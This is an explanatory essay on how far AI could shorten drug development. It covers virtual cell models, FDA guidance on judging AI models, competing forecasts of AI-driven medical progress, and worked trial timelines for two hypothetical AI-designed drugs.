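High scores can also mislead, because many genetic changes disturb a cell in similar ways. A model can do well on common measures by predicting this shared response while missing what a particular gene does. *VCBench* (2026) compares six models with three baselines on data from seven studies. To address this problem, it also tests whether a prediction can be matched to the right experiment among several candidates.

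The hardest task is to predict how a type of cell will respond to an alteration when the model's training data includes no altered cells of that type. The Virtual Cell Challenge, an open competition, tests this ability. Medical use requires the same ability, since a new patient's cells differ from those in the training data.

More computing power alone may not solve the problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that a model with 200 million parameters (adjustable numbers) beat one with 40 billion at predicting the effects of DNA variants, and concludes that data increasingly limits progress in biological AI. The largest public dataset of its kind, Tahoe-100M, covers more than 50 types of cancer cell and over 1,100 drugs, but its data come from cells in dishes and include no patient outcomes. Stanford HAI notes that current virtual cells still need experimental validation.

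Models of whole patients are at an even earlier stage. A review cited in the same report examined 149 studies of human "digital twins" and found that only 18 met the definition of the US National Academies, which requires a model to be personalized, predictive and updated as new data arrive. (The digital twins in the Alzheimer's trial would not qualify, because researchers calculate them once, before treatment.) Only 19% of the systems had been tested in real healthcare settings.

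Some of these systems seem to help patients. In a randomized trial of 150 diabetes patients, 71% of those guided by a digital twin reached healthy blood sugar levels within a year while taking less medication. But that trial tested the software as a treatment on human participants.

### Could simulation make most human trials unnecessary?

Optimists such as Amodei are counting on much better models than these. A reader of Teslo's essay argues in a comment at Asimov Press that an AI system at least as capable as the best researchers might invent simulations that give answers 100 times faster than trials. If a cure found this way were 99% certain to work in people, the trials might take only a couple of years. The weak results of today's virtual cells do not refute this argument, because it concerns systems that would find better methods.

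Skeptics reply that researchers must train and check any model of human responses on human data. A simulation also cannot reveal an effect that its makers left out. The heart drug torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol by 72% and lowered "bad" cholesterol by 25%, so a model based on cholesterol would have predicted fewer heart attacks. In a trial of about 15,000 people that ended in 2006, 93 people on the drug died, compared with 59 in the control group. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure through a mechanism unrelated to its target.

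Proving that a model is reliable also takes many human results. By the rule of three, researchers would need about 300 correct predictions in a row to show the model is wrong less than 1% of the time. They could use past trials, which is much faster than running new ones, but they would have to make sure the results were not in the model's training data. A good record on familiar targets also might not carry over to new ones.

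The skeptics are right that simulation depends on human data, but that does not mean every new drug needs a large trial. Once a model has correctly predicted the results of many similar drugs, a regulator could reasonably ask for less evidence on the next one. The FDA did something similar when it relied on cell tests for rare cystic fibrosis mutations. A model has no such record for the first drug aimed at a new Alzheimer's target, so the skeptics' case is strongest there. In their essay for the Petrie-Flom Center, Epstein and Niazi propose that developers test models used for approval against patients' outcomes, not only against other models, and show reviewers the models' training data and known failures.

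### How the FDA judges a model

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance, explains how a sponsor can show that an AI model is credible for one stated use. The sponsor takes seven steps:

1. State the question that the model should help answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence the sponsor will rely on.
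3. Assess the risk of a wrong decision.
4. Plan how to establish that the model is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for this use.

The risk in step 3 depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a mistake would be. In one FDA example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction. All participants in earlier trials stayed under observation for 24 hours, and the sponsor now wants an AI model to pick low-risk participants who can go home. Nothing else informs the decision, and a mistake could kill someone, so the risk is high. In another example, an AI system checks how full medicine vials are. A mistake would again be serious, but staff also measure a sample from each batch, which lowers the risk to medium.

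By this reasoning, a digital twin in a randomized trial needs less proof than a model that replaces the control group, because the randomized comparison still provides most of the evidence. The draft does not cover drug discovery, so a company can use AI to design a molecule without following these steps.

*FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* (Henderson) reports that the guidance was still a draft in mid-2026, more than a year after the comment period closed. Applications have included AI even without final guidance. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* mentions more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. But *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the departures of the commissioner and the chief AI officer raised doubts about how quickly the agency's AI plans would proceed. In November, FDA (2026) called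 a regulatory framework for AI a key priority.

Sponsors also lack a simple way to update a model. Makers of AI medical devices can get certain future changes approved in advance, but Henderson notes that no equivalent exists for models that support drug applications. If AI keeps improving quickly, a model validated at the start of a four-year trial may be badly outdated by the end.

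## Forecasts of AI-driven medical progress

Some forecasters expect AI to help cure nearly every disease within about a decade, while others expect medicine to keep improving at about its current pace. They disagree about how capable AI will become, how long trials will take, and whether a discovery counts as progress before patients can benefit from it. If AI as good as the best researchers arrived at the start of 2028, the first successful drugs it designed might reach patients between 2032 and 2039, depending on the disease and the rules that apply.

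### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei predicts that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and runs as millions of copies that can direct laboratory experiments.

Dario Amodei's argument rests on a small number of broadly useful discoveries, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He estimates that biologists make about one a year and that these discoveries together drive more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks a shortage of talent limits their number, because the same few people often make several of them and some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, for example, but took another 25 years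 to turn it into a gene editor. Many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could work on them at the same time. He therefore expects AI to increase the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. He is very skeptical that it could produce 100 years of progress in one year, since experiments take time and some have to follow others.

He expects results including the prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, the prevention of Alzheimer's disease and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and thinks a reduction of 95% or more is possible. At the current rate, they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% reduction would take almost 150 years. His cancer forecast therefore assumes more than a faster version of the present trend.

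Amodei assumes that trials of a drug with a large effect take about a year from start to finish, that companies test many drugs at once, and that each problem takes only "a few tries". Teslo says Amodei also gave a one-year figure in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Patel. In Patel's published transcript, however, Patel supposes a year for the sake of argument, and Amodei says only that trials will go much faster than people are used to, but "not infinitely fast".

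Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AI might help cure all disease, "maybe within the next decade or so". Dattani and Trefethen quote the remark at the start of a podcast episode that examines whether he is right.

### Other limits on progress

Trefethen contrasts such optimism with a view he considers more common among scientists and people who have developed drugs. They think the main obstacles come after discovery, in side effects, the cost of trials, the manufacture of new kinds of treatment, and health systems that don't reach everyone. Dattani similarly argues that if AI suggested new uses for existing drugs, researchers would still have to test the suggestions in cells, animals and people, and only a fraction would work. If these views are right, better AI would mostly increase the number of drugs that still need safety data.

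Laboratory work may also slow discovery itself. Responding to Amodei in *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty writes that copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells takes up to a week, and that human cells divide only about once a day. One laboratory spent six months finding out that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket had ruined an experiment. McCarty leaves clinical trials aside, so any delay from laboratory work would add to the delay from trials.

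Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, argue that the world economy is too small for the most ambitious treatments. Nobody could have mass-produced MRI scanners in 1925, however much they spent on medical research, because the scanners need liquid helium, sensitive radio electronics and fast computers. Penicillin, discovered in 1928, remained a laboratory curiosity until wartime industry learned to make it in bulk in the 1940s. They think faster trials would not be enough to extend lives past 120, and that medicine will need new industries that can, for example, build devices to repair cells.

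That is plausible for cell-repairing devices, but existing factories can make an ordinary pill, and for most pills trials take far longer than manufacturing. The conclusion also suits the authors' company, Mechanize, which works on automating jobs across the economy.

OpenAI's forecast is less ambitious. Its policy paper *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) describes trials as the longest, most expensive and most failure-prone part of drug development. It cites an estimate that AI tools could shorten the clinical phase by more than 20%, cutting about a year and a half from what it gives as an average of seven and a half years. The paper recommends easier access to medical data, access to advanced AI for universities and other research institutions, more laboratory and trial capacity, and training. None of these proposals would change ethics review or the evidence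 the FDA requires.

Teslo expects faster progress against cancer than against aging. She wants to speed up early trials so that AI can learn from more patients. Under her proposal, most first trials of small-molecule drugs in the United States could begin once an accredited ethics committee has approved them and the sponsor has notified the FDA, much as in Australia. This could improve later drugs, but it would not shorten the large trials that confirm a benefit.

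Forecasts based on past trends show much less change. The IQVIA Institute expects 70 to 80 drug launches a year over the next five years, which is about the current number. S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues (2024) studied death rates in the United States and nine of the world's longest-lived populations, and found that life expectancy has risen more slowly since 1990. They consider it unlikely that more than 15% of women or 5% of men will reach 100 in this century unless medicine slows aging. Amodei expects such a breakthrough, so past trends can't settle the disagreement.

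### When AI might match the best researchers

When highly capable AI arrives matters as much as how fast medicine progresses afterwards. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They changed their forecast after METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI.

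The same group has overestimated the pace before. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in their earlier scenario. They later raised that figure to about 75%.

Other forecasters disagree, though less than one might expect. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, while Ege Erdil, one of the three Mechanize authors, puts it at around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

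These forecasts are mainly about AI research and general expertise. An AI that can replace AI researchers won't necessarily also be the best biologist, and it will still need laboratories. A start in 2028 is therefore optimistic, but several well-informed forecasters consider it realistic.

### Two drugs designed in 2028

Suppose AI that can do the work of the best biologists arrives on January 1, 2028, and designs two drugs in six months. One is a short treatment for hospital patients with severe pneumonia, 20% of whom would otherwise die within 28 days. The other is a pill for healthy older people, 1% of whom would otherwise develop dementia each year. Both drugs work at the first attempt and cut the rate of death or dementia by 40%. Each Phase 3 trial then needs about 120 events, according to the event formula.

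The pneumonia trial needs about 750 patients to reach 120 deaths. Enrolling them takes 16 months, the industry median, and the last patient needs another month of follow-up. The dementia trial enrolls 4,000 people over 18 months and needs 15,000 person-years of observation, so it lasts about four and a half years.

The table shows the time in months under today's rules, with the fastest procedures seen anywhere, and with those procedures plus weaker evidence requirements.

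| Step | Today's rules | Fastest procedures | Weaker evidence as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI designs the drug | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Animal tests and application | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Opening the first trial | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Phase 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Gaps between phases | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Phase 2, pneumonia | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Phase 2, dementia | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Phase 3, pneumonia | 17 | 17 | 10 |
| Phase 3, dementia | 54 | 54 | 18 |
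| Final review | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total, pneumonia** | **94** | **57** | **50** |
| **Total, dementia** | **143** | **106** | **70** |
| Approval, pneumonia | November 2035 | October 2032 | March 2032 |
| Approval, dementia | December 2039 | November 2036 | November 2033 |

Under today's rules, the 12 months of preparation are based on HHS's average of 380 days, and the 6 months to open the first trial are based on the Tufts average for Phase 1. The lengths of Phases 1 and 2 are round numbers within the FDA's usual ranges. The pneumonia drug takes 5.8 years from first dose to approval and the dementia drug takes 9.9, which is realistic for drugs that succeed at the first attempt.

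With the fastest procedures, preparation takes only as long as the animal safety tests. The first trial opens in two months, as in Australia, and sponsors prepare each later trial early enough to start it two months after the previous one ends. The final review takes one month, based on the 18 days the FDA took to review Moderna's vaccine, a pace that would be hard to match outside an emergency.

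In the last column, regulators accept a 10% chance, instead of 2.5%, that a useless pneumonia drug passes its trial. This reduces the number of deaths needed for a result from 120 to about 70. For the dementia drug, they accept a blood test or brain scan as a surrogate endpoint. The trial then needs only 1,000 people, who are enrolled over 6 months and treated for 12 months.

Procedure takes up 37 months for both drugs: 16 between trials, 11 in the final review, 6 in preparing the application and 4 in opening the first trial. Ethics committees account for little of this. If waiting for their approval delayed each of the three trials by a month, that would account for 3 of the 37 months.

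The 37-month figure may be too high, because companies also use the gaps to study results and raise money, and reviewers use the final year to look for mistakes. It may be too low, because hospitals that open late slow down enrollment, and the table leaves enrollment time unchanged.

The stricter evidence requirements add 7 months for the pneumonia drug and 36 for the dementia drug. Logistics and biology account for most of the remaining time, which is 50 months for the pneumonia drug and 70 for the dementia drug. In the pneumonia trials, researchers spend most of the time finding patients, because each patient needs only 28 days of follow-up.

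The dementia drug would be approved three years sooner, but before anyone knew whether a better test result means less dementia. The FDA took a similar risk in 2021, when it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because the drug cleared the protein amyloid from patients' brains. Experts disputed whether aducanumab slowed the disease, and its maker discontinued it in 2024 without finishing the confirmatory trial.

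Amodei's ten years would end at the end of 2037. Under today's rules, the pneumonia drug would be approved in time, but the dementia drug would be about two years late. To meet the deadline, AI would have to start designing a pneumonia drug by March 2030 under today's rules, or by April 2033 with the fastest procedures. A century's worth of new treatments could therefore reach patients by 2038 only if AI made most of the necessary discoveries early in the decade or trials became much faster.

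### The assumptions that matter most

The dementia result depends most on the size of the drug's effect. If the pill cut the rate of dementia by 60%, Phase 3 would take about two years instead of four and a half. If it cut the rate by 20%, a trial with the same 4,000 people would take more than 18 years. With the original 40% effect, a trial that enrolled 8,000 people over the same 18 months would take about 2.6 years.

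Both drugs also succeed on the first attempt, which few drugs do. Suppose the first pneumonia drug fails at the end of Phase 2, and AI uses the results to design a better one. Starting again adds 55 months under today's rules and 37 with the fastest procedures. The total delay from procedure therefore rises by 18 months, from 37 to 55, because the second drug needs much of the same paperwork.

Companies can avoid some of this delay by testing several drugs at once. If each drug has a 29% chance of passing Phase 2, the current industry rate, and the outcomes are independent, five drugs give an 82% chance that at least one passes. But drugs aimed at the same wrong target would probably all fail.

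If AI of this kind arrives earlier or later, the results shift by the same number of years. If it arrives in 2040, Erdil's median date for full automation, then under today's rules the pneumonia drug reaches patients in 2047 and the dementia drug in 2051.

### Discoveries, approvals and better health

A forecast that AI will "cure" a disease by a certain year could refer to any of several dates. These are the dates for the two drugs under today's rules.

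| Event | Pneumonia drug | Dementia drug |
|---|---|---|
| AI finishes the design | July 2028 | July 2028 |
| First volunteer receives a dose | January 2030 | January 2030 |
| Phase 3 ends | November 2034 | December 2038 |
| Approval | November 2035 | December 2039 |

Rules on human trials barely affect how soon AI can design a drug, unless it needs new data from patients to do so. Ethics review, consent and recruitment can delay the trial result, and regulators' evidence requirements often determine how long the trial lasts. The final review happens after the trial, so it delays only approval.

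The health of the population improves later still. If half of older people took the dementia pill, there would be about 20% fewer new cases each year. The number of people living with dementia would fall more slowly, because the pill would not cure those who already had it. The benefit would also depend on the pill's price, its supply and people's willingness to take it daily while healthy. In his interview with Patel, Amodei points out that polio persists in some places after 50 years of vaccination. He worries less about regulators in rich countries than about people in poor ones, who may not get the new cures at all.

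His forecast for lifespan is the hardest to check. Even the oldest person alive in 2028 could not turn 150 before about 2060. By 2038, researchers could at most show that a treatment lowers death rates or slows some measure of aging, and then calculate how long people might live.

Amodei could therefore be right that AI will produce a century of discoveries in ten years, even if most of the benefit to patients comes in the 2040s.

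### Whether the rules would stay the same

Most of these dates are based on the rules staying the same for up to 12 years. The rules will probably change, especially if AI produces many more drugs. In the interview, Amodei says he expects the approval system to get "jammed up". Suppose a regulator can review 60 new drugs a year and starts receiving 100. After three years, it would have a backlog of 120 applications, or two years' work.

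Congress dealt with such a backlog in 1992 by letting the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers. OpenAI's paper reports that the agency's review time has since fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9.

Patients can also force regulators to change their rules. In 1986, researchers stopped a trial of the AIDS drug AZT early because 19 patients on placebo had died, compared with one on the drug. The FDA approved AZT in March 1987, about 20 months after the first volunteer received a dose. In 1988, more than a thousand protesters surrounded the agency's headquarters to demand faster access to other AIDS drugs, and in 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval. A few very effective AI-designed drugs could create similar pressure. But AZT shows why regulators want to test each use of a drug. A large European trial later found that giving AZT early to infected people without symptoms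 did not help them live longer.

A disaster could lead to stricter rules, as thalidomide and the death of Jesse Gelsinger did. If AI led to ten times as many new drugs entering first human trials, and each was as safe as today's, there would be about ten times as many serious accidents. The public might blame AI for them, even if AI-designed drugs were no more dangerous than others.

Amodei wants regulators to expect more drugs that are clearly safe and effective, and to remove requirements designed for drugs that "barely work". But regulators can't tell in advance which kind a drug is. They could let trials end early when the benefit is very large, as happened in the AZT trial, and still require long trials for drugs with smaller effects.

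Drugs with slow endpoints have the most time to benefit from reform. Under today's rules, the dementia drug would not enter Phase 3 until June 2034. If regulators accepted a reliable surrogate endpoint by then, the drug could still reach patients three years sooner, but researchers would have to start collecting evidence for it well before then.
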